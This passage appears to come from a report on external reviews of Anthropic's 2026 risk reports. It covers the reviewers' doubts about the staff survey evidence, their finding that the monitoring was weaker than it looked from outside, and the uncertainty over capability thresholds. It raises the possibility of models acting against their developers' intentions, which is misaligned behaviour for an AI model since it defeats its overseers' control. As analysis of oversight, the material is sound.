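METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how the strategy works in practice. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no.

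METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Evidence from after the release persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Although the model turned out to be safe in this respect, the report had not established that, and the later evidence came too late to inform the release decision.

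The October review covered a different danger, that the models might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their judgement only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

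Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the public version left out made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

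A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had much more access to private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. So even after studying existing models in detail, the company and its reviewers could not be sure whether the models had crossed it. A safety margin can absorb this kind of uncertainty only if people act when a model might have crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof.

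The October finding is the most vulnerable to a sudden jump in abilities. If a model is safe mainly because it is too weak to do much harm, the finding holds only while the model stays weak. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment. The August report covered models up to 15 July. By November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored well above its best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and that model needed a new assessment.
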